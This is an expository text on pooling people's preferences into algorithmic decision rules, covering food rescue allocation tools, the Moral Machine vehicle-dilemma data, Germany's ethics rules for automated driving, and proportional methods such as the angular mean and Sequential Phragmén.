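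To develop the new tool, Food Rescue Hero first worked with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, to identify the facts that matter in choosing a recipient. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't received anything for a while. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention stakeholder models or votes in its description of the tool. The tool also leaves out local food insecurity, because the available data don't cover every area the platform serves, but most of the WeBuildAI participants' models gave considerable weight to this kind of need.

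Food Rescue Hero doesn't explain why it chose this approach, but a platform with partners in many cities would otherwise have had to recruit and model a new set of participants in each one. Ridge, writing for the platform in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that organisations in the lowest quarter for deliveries have received twice as many since the tool's launch. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from the tool's maker and has no comparison group. An organisation that usually gets two deliveries but happened to get one just before the launch would have doubled its deliveries even without the tool.

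### Later research on food rescue

Much of the later research with 412 Food Rescue addressed the shortage of volunteers, which had been left out of the simulation. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* presents a model that predicts whether anyone will claim a delivery, so that dispatchers can plan a backup. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that the charity adopted a new schedule for notifying volunteers. The same project developed a program that chooses whom to notify about each delivery, and in a randomised trial it increased the share of deliveries that volunteers claimed. Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *RescueLens*, used language models to help the staff sort through volunteers' comments and act on them. This lets volunteers report problems as they arise but does not give them a vote on where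 the food goes.

In Indiana, one of the WeBuildAI researchers helped automate the whole decision without any votes. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes a system for truck drivers carrying food that a buyer has rejected. It finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per food-insecure person in its area. If that food bank refuses, the system tries another, and after five refusals a person takes over. The system went into use in April 2024.

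This rule guarantees that no driver has to travel more than three times the shortest route that passes through a food bank, because going to the nearest food bank and back is at most twice that route, and the trip from start to destination is at most the route itself. Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee drivers a lower limit and still guarantee a meaningful degree of fairness. In their simulations for Indiana, the average detour was 12 per cent. A charity could explain this rule to its drivers in two sentences, which would be hard with 23 sets of weights.

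MealConnect's old system offered a donation to one agency at a time, gave each 90 minutes to answer and gave up after four rejections. To deal with refusals, the researchers proposed offering it to several agencies at once with a 45-minute limit, and using a ranking to choose among those that said yes. In simulations, this reduced waste and made the distribution more equal. According to Stanford University, Feeding America adopted some of the recommendations, including the shorter wait. Benadè and Alptekinoglu (2023) study another platform, where the first organisation to claim a donation gets it. They prove in *Achieving Rawlsian Justice in Food Rescue* that controlling when each organisation hears about a donation can produce any desired division of the food.

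Somebody still has to decide which division is desirable, and these projects choose differently. Food Drop aims for equal amounts of food per food-insecure person, while Suggested Nonprofits favours organisations that have waited a long time. A pantry with 20 clients that received a carload a month ago could rank near the top by waiting time and near the bottom by food per person. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025) tries to balance volunteer support between regions, because volunteers are concentrated downtown. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) notes that fairness has no universal standard and that few studies help practitioners choose a definition.

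## Averaging many people into one model: autonomous-vehicle dilemmas

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights from models of 1.3 million people in advance, because a car whose brakes have failed, unlike a dispatcher at a food charity, has no time to collect a vote from each model. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge imaginary accidents involving self-driving cars.

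### What the Moral Machine asked

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions made there up to December 2017 by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each question showed two pictures of a self-driving car with failed brakes. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other, it swerved and killed another. Participants clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, staying on course killed two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving killed the man, woman and boy riding in the car.

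Each group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included doctors, athletes, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Each session had 13 questions. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high against low social status. The program also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing.

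Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities, such as those of sparing the young and sparing the old. The difference for age was 49 percentage points, so people saved the young about three times in four when a young group faced an old one. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People moderately favoured pedestrians who crossed legally over jaywalkers. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. They cared little whether the car swerved or whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians. When a single character stood on each side, people spared criminals less often than dogs but more often than cats.

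Preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 participants into three groups. In the Eastern group, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, people favoured the young and those of high status much less than elsewhere. In the Southern group, which is mainly Latin America, France and some countries under French influence, people favoured both much more and had an unusually strong preference for sparing women. The Western group covers North America and much of Europe. People in more unequal countries made a bigger distinction between high-status and low-status characters. Those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers.

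The participants had chosen to visit the website. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave their details, only 27 per cent were women, and most participants had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. This imbalance may matter less than it seems, because no preference changed direction between groups that differed in gender, age, education, income, politics or religion. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population on gender, age, income and education, every preference except the weak one about passengers and pedestrians kept its direction and rank. But reweighting can't correct for traits that a census doesn't record, such as an interest in self-driving cars.

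Awad and colleagues say their data shouldn't be the final word on what society wants, but that their sample probably resembles the people who will use driverless cars first. Such a sample is useful for predicting what early customers will accept, but pedestrians risk being hit whether or not they would ever buy a driverless car.

### From 1.3 million models to one

Noothigattu and colleagues used a smaller set of the website's data, with 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 features of the group that would die: the number of characters of each of the 20 types, the total number, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The features didn't include whether the car had to swerve, so the model can't represent any preference for staying on course.

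They then fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the random utility model they had also used for food donations, to each person's answers, with one weight per feature. Here, each person had answered only about 14 comparisons. With more weights than answers, many sets of weights can usually reproduce all of a person's answers. No finite weights then fit best, as with the volunteer who had answered only two questions, and the size of the fitted weights depends on details of the fitting method. People with larger weights pull the average further.

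Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. They point to later work by Moral Machine researcher Richard Kim and others, who assumed that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. This assumption lets each model learn from other people's answers, and the resulting models predicted people's choices more accurately.

The next step was to combine the models. Ideally, the combined model would reproduce the mix of rankings that the individual models predict. Noothigattu and colleagues had no practical formula for that, so they looked for a model whose scores were as close as possible to the average of everyone's scores. They proved that taking the plain mean of the individual models' weights produces such a model.

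The car then only has to score each outcome with the averaged model and choose the one with the higher score. Suppose the model subtracts 1 point for each adult killed, 1.4 for each child and 0.8 for each elderly person, and adds back 0.3 if the victims were crossing illegally. With these invented weights, staying on course in the example with the three elderly jaywalkers scores 3 × (−0.8) + 0.3 = −2.1. Swerving kills two adults and a child and scores −2 − 1.4 = −3.4, so the car stays on course.

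A single set of weights would also apply in every country, so the car would value youth equally in Tokyo and Bogotá, although people in Japan and Colombia disagree about how much youth should count. The result also depends on where the website was popular. In Awad and colleagues' data, one country supplied 448,125 participants and another 101. A plain average gives the first country more than 4,400 times as much influence as the second, whatever their populations. A manufacturer could average the weights separately for each country, but the car could still go against the preferences of a minority within a country every time.

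### Why the voting rules agree

The averaged model is probabilistic, so it predicts a distribution of rankings rather than a single ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues treat this distribution as an electorate, where each ranking's probability is the share of voters who hold it. They proved that almost any reasonable voting rule a planner might apply to this electorate gives the same winner.

Their proof uses a relation called swap-dominance. Alternative a swap-dominates alternative b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

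Among the five voters in the pantry example, neither A nor B swap-dominates the other. Three voters rank the pantries A, B, C and nobody ranks them B, A, C, so B doesn't dominate A. Two voters rank them B, C, A and nobody ranks them A, C, B, so A doesn't dominate B. Voting rules can therefore choose different winners, and here plurality and Copeland's method elect A, while the Borda count elects B.

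The table replaces the five voters with their average, which gave A 3 points, B 9 and C −20. It divides these scores by ten so that chance has a visible effect, and uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings.

| Ranking | Share of the five voters | Share predicted by the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 0% | 57% |
| A, B, C | 60% | 32% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 6% |
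| A, C, B | 0% | 2% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 2% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 1% |

B now swap-dominates A, because each ranking with B above A is more common than the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Plurality, Copeland's method and the Borda count all elect B. Yet none of the five real voters holds the most common ranking in this electorate, and 65 per cent of the electorate prefers B to A, although three of the five real voters prefer A.

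Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem covers any set of rankings generated by a single Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model. The alternative with the highest average score wins, or at least ties for first place, under every voting rule that meets the following conditions:

- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all alternatives alike.
- Moving an alternative up in someone's ranking never hurts that alternative.

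In these models, every alternative's score varies randomly to the same degree. If a has a higher average score than b, a random draw that puts a ahead is at least as likely as the same draw with their scores exchanged, so a swap-dominates b.

Suppose that a rule elects b but not a. For each ranking with a above b, let k be the number by which its voters outnumber those of its counterpart, and swap a and b on k of its ballots. This moves b up and a down, so b must still win and a must still lose. But the new votes are the old ones with a and b swapped throughout, so a rule that treats all alternatives alike must now elect a and not b. This contradiction shows that no such rule can elect b without also electing a.

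The voting rules agree because averaging has removed the disagreements they would have handled differently. It replaced volunteers and pantry workers, who want different things, with copies of one person who tends to prefer B but sometimes chooses otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a small number of models might represent the voters more accurately than one, but note that their theory would then no longer apply. A planner who kept separate models for volunteers and pantry workers would again have to choose a voting rule.

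*Arrow's Theorem* doesn't apply here for the same reason. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under the averaged model, removing losing alternatives never changes the winner of the Borda count or Copeland's method. Closing pantry C can't move the food from B to A, because the averaged scores of A and B don't depend on C. The planner gets this consistency by adding up different people's scores, a step Arrow considered meaningless.

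*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to other definitions of dominance, including one in which a majority prefers the dominant alternative. For common models, all the definitions select the same alternative, and the paper argues that this agreement justifies the choice. But the majority is counted among the model's predicted rankings. In the table, most of those rankings place B above A, while most real voters prefer A.

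The same paper says people shouldn't be able to gain by lying or by voting several times. An open website is vulnerable to both.

### What the accuracy tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting and the averaging separately. The simulated cases in the table had five alternatives each, and the Moral Machine cases had between two and ten.

| Step tested | Voters | Choice treated as correct | Match |
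|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting, 30 answers per person | 20 simulated, 10 features | Borda winner under the true weights | 84.3% |
| Fitting, 100 answers per person | 20 simulated, 10 features | Borda winner under the true weights | 92.4% |
| Fitting, 30 answers per person | 20 simulated, 20 features | Borda winner under the true weights | 74.6% |
| Fitting, 100 answers per person | 20 simulated, 20 features | Borda winner under the true weights | 88.2% |
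| Averaging | Simulated, 10 features | Borda winner over the separate true models | up to 93.9% |
| Averaging | Moral Machine participants | Borda winner over the separate fitted models | 95.1–98.2% |

Each real participant gave fewer answers, about more features, than any of these simulated voters. But there were far more real participants, and random errors tend to cancel out in a large group. With 30 answers each, doubling the number of simulated voters from 20 to 40 raised the match from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or poorly informed users to cancel out too, but it won't if many people misread the pictures in the same way.

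Nobody could run the fitting test on the Moral Machine data because the participants' true weights are unknown. The averaging test assumes the fitted models are correct, but using all 1.3 million participants' models was too slow. Noothigattu and colleagues instead repeatedly picked a random participant and drew a ranking from that person's model, then applied the Borda count to those rankings.

With two alternatives, the averaged model's choice differed from the estimated majority's in only 1.8 per cent of cases, and some of those differences may reflect sampling error. Reversals like the one in the pantry example therefore seem rare in this data. They could be more common in dilemmas where people are almost evenly split, and the overall figure doesn't show how often the model matches the majority in those.

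### Forced choices and equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that the car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each feature. Half had to choose which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

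When people had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7 per cent saved women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80 per cent also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer for every feature except the number of people, where most still wanted to save more lives.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's creators objected that the first two options mentioned killing one group to save the other, while the equal-treatment option didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray had already given 843 Americans a more neutral option, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But according to the reply, support for equal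 treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On jaywalking, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also argues that Moral Machine users could have ignored age by choosing on other grounds, such as who was crossing legally, and that the data would have shown no preference about age if millions had done this. This is true, but people who want a car to ignore age might still use age to break a tie when they have to choose. If 80 per cent of users had ignored age, the other 20 per cent could have produced a gap of at most 20 points, but the actual gap was 49. The two groups of participants may have differed, or the wording may have inflated the 80 per cent figure. But the kidney survey with the coin toss showed the same pattern.

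Unpublished data from the Moral Machine provided better evidence. After their 13 decisions, users could set a slider for each of the nine preferences, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. Most people still leaned towards saving humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally. The decisions and sliders clearly conflicted only on status, where people favoured high-status characters in their decisions but equal treatment on the sliders.

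However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own earlier choices. Someone who had saved children in the dilemmas would find the age slider already set towards the young, and might move it only part of the way back. The creators found much the same pattern when they looked only at people who had moved a given slider, but those people had also started from an estimate based on their earlier choices.

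The two sides therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. In both sets of data, equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and status. A model fitted to the forced choices would still use all three, because those choices don't show that people objected to them. When Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and one that also considered personal features, 89.9 per cent chose the first. Age remains in dispute, so the planner would have to ask about it directly, with wording that mentions the deaths under every option.

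### Small risks instead of certain deaths

The Moral Machine's scenarios assume that the car can identify exactly who is in front of it and predict with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic and say they needed the simplification to keep the project manageable. They also note that cars will more often face situations where harm is possible but not inevitable, and will have to divide the risk among the people on the road.

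Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist while a car with four people in it approaches from the other direction. The planner compares two paths, with invented risks of death per million such manoeuvres:

| Path | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to each person in the other car | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Further from the cyclist | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A car that minimises expected deaths passes close to the cyclist, while one that keeps the highest risk to any one person as low as possible moves away. Both objectives are reasonable, and the planner can't use the Moral Machine answers to choose between them, because every participant compared certain deaths. Multiplying the averaged weights by the probabilities of death would assume the first objective, which no participant was asked about.

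The car may also misidentify people. If it assigns a 60 per cent probability to a figure being a child, a planner using the averaged model needs a rule for how much of the weight for children to apply. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that their features are too coarse because they omit probabilities and degrees of harm. Later surveys could include both, though people may find a choice between risks of 2 and 5 in a million harder to understand than a picture of an accident.

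Awad and colleagues argue that society should agree on rules for unavoidable accidents, however rare they are. A rule for rare accidents can still be useful, but their rarity affects how much attention it deserves. A car might overtake thousands of cyclists without ever having to choose which of two groups to kill, so small differences in how it passes cyclists could matter more for safety.

### Popular preferences and German rules

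Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on self-driving cars in 2016. The Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out the commission's 20 rules. On 23 August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

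Some of the rules match the Moral Machine results. Cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", although the commission also forbids offsetting victims against one another. But the rules strictly prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The averaged model would break this rule whenever it favoured a child over an elderly person.

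Awad and colleagues don't think governments have to follow public opinion on these dilemmas, but they warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car kills a child. A survey is useful for forecasting such reactions even if governments don't use it to set the rule. Unpopular rules may also put off buyers.

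Noothigattu and colleagues would have the car use the averaged model only when it has no technical way to avoid the accident and legal rules don't settle what it should do. They accept that using gender and profession to decide who lives is contentious, and propose adding ethical and legal principles over time, with the averaged model as a fallback.

Applying the German rules in this way would leave little for the model to determine. The planner would have to replace the 20 character types with counts of people and animals, and the commission has already put people ahead of animals. That leaves the number of people, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Almost everyone agrees that the car should save more people, though the law may not allow it to consider the number. People care little whether those at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and the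 commission's rule that those who create a risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people may settle that question anyway. The main question left for a vote would be how much jaywalking should count against someone, on which Bigman and Gray's participants were almost evenly split.

The commission also stated, in its eighth rule, that choices between human lives depend on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour, so no one could program them in advance in a way that is ethically beyond question. It wanted engineers to prevent dilemmas, for example through better brakes and more defensive driving. That is a sensible priority, but programming will still influence what a car does when it can't avoid a collision.

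The German rules came from expert discussion, without a public vote. The commission's 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. It also included the president of an automobile club and the chairman of a consumer federation, but nobody from a pedestrians' organisation. Experts can recognise an unlawful preference that an average would include, but a panel chosen by a minister also leaves some groups unrepresented. Awad and colleagues hoped that their experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. They also think people's views may change once self-driving cars have killed identifiable victims, in which case a manufacturer would have to repeat the survey and recalculate the average.

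## Keeping minorities represented under one fixed rule

Repeating the survey would bring the average up to date, but it wouldn't help people whom the majority outvotes every time. After an ordinary election, the losers can hope to win the next one. A fixed rule weighs the same features the same way in every decision, so a group that loses one comparison because of those weights will lose every similar one. A single load of food sent to the wrong pantry matters little, but if a charity places 5,000 loads a year and the same people lose every dispute, they have had no say, however carefully the planner surveyed them.

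Even if stakeholders vote afresh on every decision, a bloc of 51 per cent can win every time, as Chandak, Goel and Peters point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024). The planner therefore has to check how often each group gets its way over the whole run of decisions.

### How averaging shrinks a minority's share

A minority's preferences are rarely the exact opposite of the majority's. More often, the two groups disagree on only some things. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how a minority fares in this case when everyone's weights are combined by taking their plain mean, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done for vehicle dilemmas. They assumed that there are two groups and that everyone within a group holds the same weights.

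Their analysis treats each set of weights as an arrow on a graph, with driving time on one axis and poverty on the other. In the first pantry example, the volunteer took off 3 points per minute and added 1 per point of poverty, while the pantry worker took off 1 and added 2. Their arrows are 45 degrees apart. Feffer and colleagues give all the arrows the same length and prove that two groups agree on this share of comparisons:

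agreement = 1 − angle / 180°

The volunteer and the pantry worker would therefore agree 75 per cent of the time. The difference between two pantries is also an arrow, and a person's choice depends on which side of the line at right angles to her weights it falls. The two people's lines cross at 45 degrees, so they disagree about arrows in two 45-degree wedges, which make up a quarter of the circle. The formula assumes that the alternatives are "spherically symmetric", meaning they are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of the graph.

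Of the comparisons that the groups dispute, the minority wins a share equal to the angle between the average and the majority's weights, divided by the angle between the two groups. The formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 39% | 18% |
| 90° | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 26% | 6% |
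| 170° | 11% | 2% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

Averaging is nearly proportional when the groups are fairly close, but the minority's share collapses as they approach opposition.

Suppose 60 per cent of a charity's voters want food to go to large organisations and 40 per cent want it to go to small ones. Both groups also care slightly about how long an organisation has waited. With size and waiting time on comparable scales, the majority's weights are 0.996 for size and 0.087 for waiting, and the minority's are −0.996 and 0.087. The two weight vectors are 170 degrees apart. Averaging all the voters' weights cancels most of the weight on size but leaves 0.199 in the majority's favour, more than twice the weight on waiting. The resulting rule agrees with the majority on 90 per cent of comparisons and with the minority on 16 per cent, including about 6 per cent on which the two groups already agreed.

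Real groups are never this uniform. Feffer and colleagues assumed uniformity to isolate the effect of averaging, and they argue that the problem remains when people within a group differ.

### When groups exaggerate

Averaging also gives groups a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that bring the average exactly to its true position. If the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

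Suppose 60 per cent of voters are volunteers and 40 per cent are pantry workers, with the weights from the pantry example. If everyone reports honestly, the pantry workers win 39 per cent of the disputes. In the stable outcome, both groups misreport. The volunteers claim to count poverty against a pantry, with weights of −0.92 per minute and −0.40 per point of poverty, and the pantry workers claim to favour long drives, with weights of 0.32 and 0.95. The average weights are −0.42 and 0.14, which match the volunteers' true ratio of three to one, so the pantry workers win none of the disputes.

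A stable outcome doesn't always exist. With a 40 per cent minority, there is none once the groups are more than about 138 degrees apart, and each group can keep finding a better reply to the other's latest claim. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group needn't conspire, as long as each knows where the average lies and how large the groups are. Both are hard to know while a survey is in progress, and people who answer pairwise comparisons can't enter false weights directly. Strategic misreporting is a greater danger when a planner repeats the survey after publishing the average.

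Two alternatives remove the incentive to lie in this setting, but both have drawbacks. If the planner takes the median of each weight separately, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest, because the median is always the majority's weight. The planner could instead draw one person at random and use her weights. The minority then has a 40 per cent chance of setting the rule, so its expected share is exactly proportional. But if the planner draws only once and keeps the result, one group still loses every dispute for as long as the rule lasts. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who objected that such a lottery leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

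### A standard for the long run

Baharav and colleagues turned the complaint about averaging into a standard, called individual proportionality. If a group makes up a share α of the voters, the collective ranking should agree with the group's own ranking on at least a share α of all pairs. A group's level is

level = share of pairs on which the rule agrees with the group / the group's share of the voters

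and a level of 1 or more meets the standard. The long-run version averages each group's level over many batches, where a batch is a set of alternatives that the planner ranks together, such as the pantries open for one load. The rule is then only as good as the level of its worst-off group.

In the example with large and small organisations, the arithmetic mean gives the majority a level of 1.49 and the minority 0.40. The minority's level can fall as low as zero, which happens when the groups are exact opposites.

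Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. The arithmetic mean minimises the sum of squared straight-line distances to everyone's weights, while the angular mean minimises the sum of squared angles. If two groups are 170 degrees apart, the angular mean lies 40 per cent of the way along the arc from the majority to the minority, which is 68 degrees from the majority and 102 from the minority.

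| Rule | Weight on size | Weight on waiting time | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's own weights | 1.00 | 0.09 | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.92 | 0.40 | 90% | 16% | 11% |
| Angular mean | 0.29 | 0.96 | 62% | 43% | 40% |

They prove that the angular mean meets the long-run standard for any number of groups if the alternatives are spherically symmetric. The proof shows that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180 degrees from a group with a share α. For a 40 per cent group, the limit is 108 degrees, which guarantees 40 per cent agreement. If the angular mean were further away, the planner could swing it 144 degrees round the circle so that it approached the group from the other side. This would reduce the sum of squared angles, which is impossible because the angular mean already minimises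 that sum.

The angular mean has no known formula, so a computer has to search for it, usually starting from the arithmetic mean. A small error does limited harm, since being 9 degrees off lowers each group's agreement by at most 5 percentage points.

The table also shows that the angular mean compromises by giving most of the weight to waiting time, which neither group cares much about. A small organisation beats a large one if it has waited 0.3 units longer for each unit of difference in size, compared with 2.3 units under the arithmetic mean. This seems reasonable here, because both groups think waiting should count for something. If the groups were exact opposites, however, the angular mean would have to put weight on a feature that nobody cares about. The minority would still get its share, but that feature could just as well count for an organisation as against it.

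### What the guarantee leaves out

The result depends on how the planner measures the features. If it recorded driving time in hours instead of minutes, the volunteer's weights would be −180 and 1, and the pantry worker's would be −60 and 2. The angle between them would shrink from 45 degrees to less than 2 degrees, even though their preferences hadn't changed. The planner should therefore rescale the features so that they vary by similar amounts. Baharav and colleagues consider symmetry natural for features such as percentiles of unrelated traits. Even these would fill a square on the graph rather than a circle, and poverty and income are closely related. But in their experiments with other distributions, the angular mean stayed proportional.

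Individual proportionality also counts pairs on which everybody agrees. A 40 per cent minority that is 90 degrees from the majority agrees with it on half of all pairs, so a rule that followed the majority in every dispute would still pass. Baharav and colleagues call these agreements a "free win" and, for two groups, also measured each group's share of the disputed pairs alone. The angular mean passes this stricter test because its position on the arc gives each group exactly its proportional share of the disputes.

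Another gap is that the standard does not treat people with similar but not identical views as a group. If 40 people in 100 hold slightly different versions of the same view, each has a separate claim to 1 per cent of the pairs. The angular mean would probably change little if their views were close enough, but the theorem no longer guarantees them 40 per cent.

A rule that is proportional over the long run can also give one group nothing in a particular batch. Suppose a third of voters want small organisations ranked first, the rest want large ones ranked first, and a batch contains three organisations that differ almost entirely in size. The smaller group's proportional share is one of the three pairwise comparisons. But a fixed set of weights will rank the three from largest to smallest or from smallest to largest, so one group wins all three comparisons. Baharav and colleagues prove that,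 for this reason, no fixed linear rule can always meet the standard when the planner finds the worst-off group in each batch separately and then averages across batches. The shortfall shrinks as batches grow, because the alternatives in a large batch seldom differ almost entirely in one respect.

### Tests on vehicle, kidney and food data

Baharav and colleagues compared five rules using weights fitted to real answers. The vehicle data came from the Moral Machine, with one set of weights for each of 137 countries. The kidney data covered the 404 people in Keswani and colleagues' study of changing answers, and the food data covered 19 participants from 412 Food Rescue. For each dataset, Baharav and colleagues generated 2,000 batches of ten random alternatives.

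With all the features included, every rule easily met the standard, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. The angle between two voters' weights averaged 21 degrees in the vehicle data, 57 in the kidney data and 62 in the food data. The vehicle figure is little evidence of how much individuals disagree, because pooling each country's answers averaged out the disagreements within that country.

The standard is also very easy to meet with so many voters. When each of 404 people counts separately, a person's share is about 0.25 per cent of the pairs. In the original kidney data, the worst-off person had a level of about 135 even though she agreed with the collective ranking on only a third of the pairs, less than the half she could expect from a random ranking. The worst-off country in the vehicle data agreed with the ranking on about 81 per cent of the pairs.

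To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most in each dataset: large women and male executives in the vehicle data, past alcoholism and criminal records in the kidney data, and the time since the last donation and total past donations in the food data. The table gives the long-run level of the worst-off voter. The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances to everyone's weights.

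| Rule | Food | Kidney | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Geometric median | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Angular mean | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Borda count | 1.7 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 | 76 | 30 |

Of the three fixed sets of weights, only the angular mean met the standard on all three datasets. The Borda count did better than the angular mean on two of them, because it can respond to each batch. Meeting the standard does not prove that everyone has a meaningful say, since the angular mean's level of 3.3 in the kidney data means that somebody agreed with less than 1 per cent of the comparisons.

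The angular mean had a clearer advantage when the researchers also selected small sets of voters who formed a few widely separated camps. With these voters, the levels for the Borda count, the arithmetic mean and the geometric median stayed close to 1 and often fell below it, while the angular mean's level rose steadily with the number of voters. The researchers couldn't run this test with all the features, because no selection of voters disagreed enough. In two smaller kidney studies, all five rules met the standard even with only two features.

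These results suggest that the angular mean is a safeguard against a kind of conflict that the three projects didn't have. Who took part and what they were asked may partly explain why they didn't have it. For example, the food participants came from one charity's contacts, and the features left out anything that might have revealed clients' race. A planner can check whether it needs the safeguard by calculating the angles between its own voters' weights. If they fall into two camps 150 degrees apart, the plain average will underrepresent the smaller one.

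### Rules that take turns

A planner that doesn't use one fixed set of weights can let past results influence the next decision. Chandak and colleagues study voting rules that do this, with each voter approving one or more options in every round. The basic aim is that if a share α of the voters all approve some option in every round, they should get their way in at least a share α of the rounds.

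The simplest of their rules is Sequential Phragmén, named after a nineteenth-century proposal for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates a burden of 1, which the rule divides among voters who approve of it. The rule picks the option that leaves the most heavily burdened of those voters with the smallest total. Suppose that three volunteers always approve pantry A and two pantry workers always approve pantry B:

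| Load | Burden per volunteer if A wins | Burden per pantry worker if B wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | A |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | B |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Tie, say A |
| 5 | 4/3 | 1 | B |

After five loads, everyone carries a burden of 1 and the cycle starts again. The volunteers have won three loads and the pantry workers two, in proportion to their numbers.

Sequential Phragmén needs no knowledge of future loads, but its guarantee counts a group as getting its way if any one member approves the decision, and that member can differ from round to round. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, six out of ten voters all approve the same option in each of ten rounds, yet each of the six approves only five of the decisions. The Method of Equal Shares guarantees that at least one of the six would approve six decisions, but the planner must know the number of rounds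 in advance. Proportional Approval Voting gives the strongest guarantees, but it needs everyone's votes for every round before making the first decision. Of the three rules, a charity that learns about each load when the phone rings could use only Sequential Phragmén unmodified.

Chandak and colleagues also tested such rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model for each country and used its top choice in each new dilemma as that country's vote. They compared the results with those of a single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country. Unless the countries had very similar preferences, the voting rules distributed satisfaction much more evenly than the single model did.

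Proportional Sequential Borda, which performed best in Baharav and colleagues' tests, puts the Borda winner first, reduces each voter's weight according to how much she contributed to that win, and then fills the next place in the same way. A voter with a share α of the weight is guaranteed to agree with the ranking on at least a share α of pairs, rounded down to a whole number. But the weights reset with each batch, and the first choice is always the ordinary Borda winner, so a food charity that uses only the first place would send every load where the Borda count would, and the minority would gain nothing. The rule suits a planner that uses the whole ranking, such as a charity working down a list of twelve pantries until one accepts.

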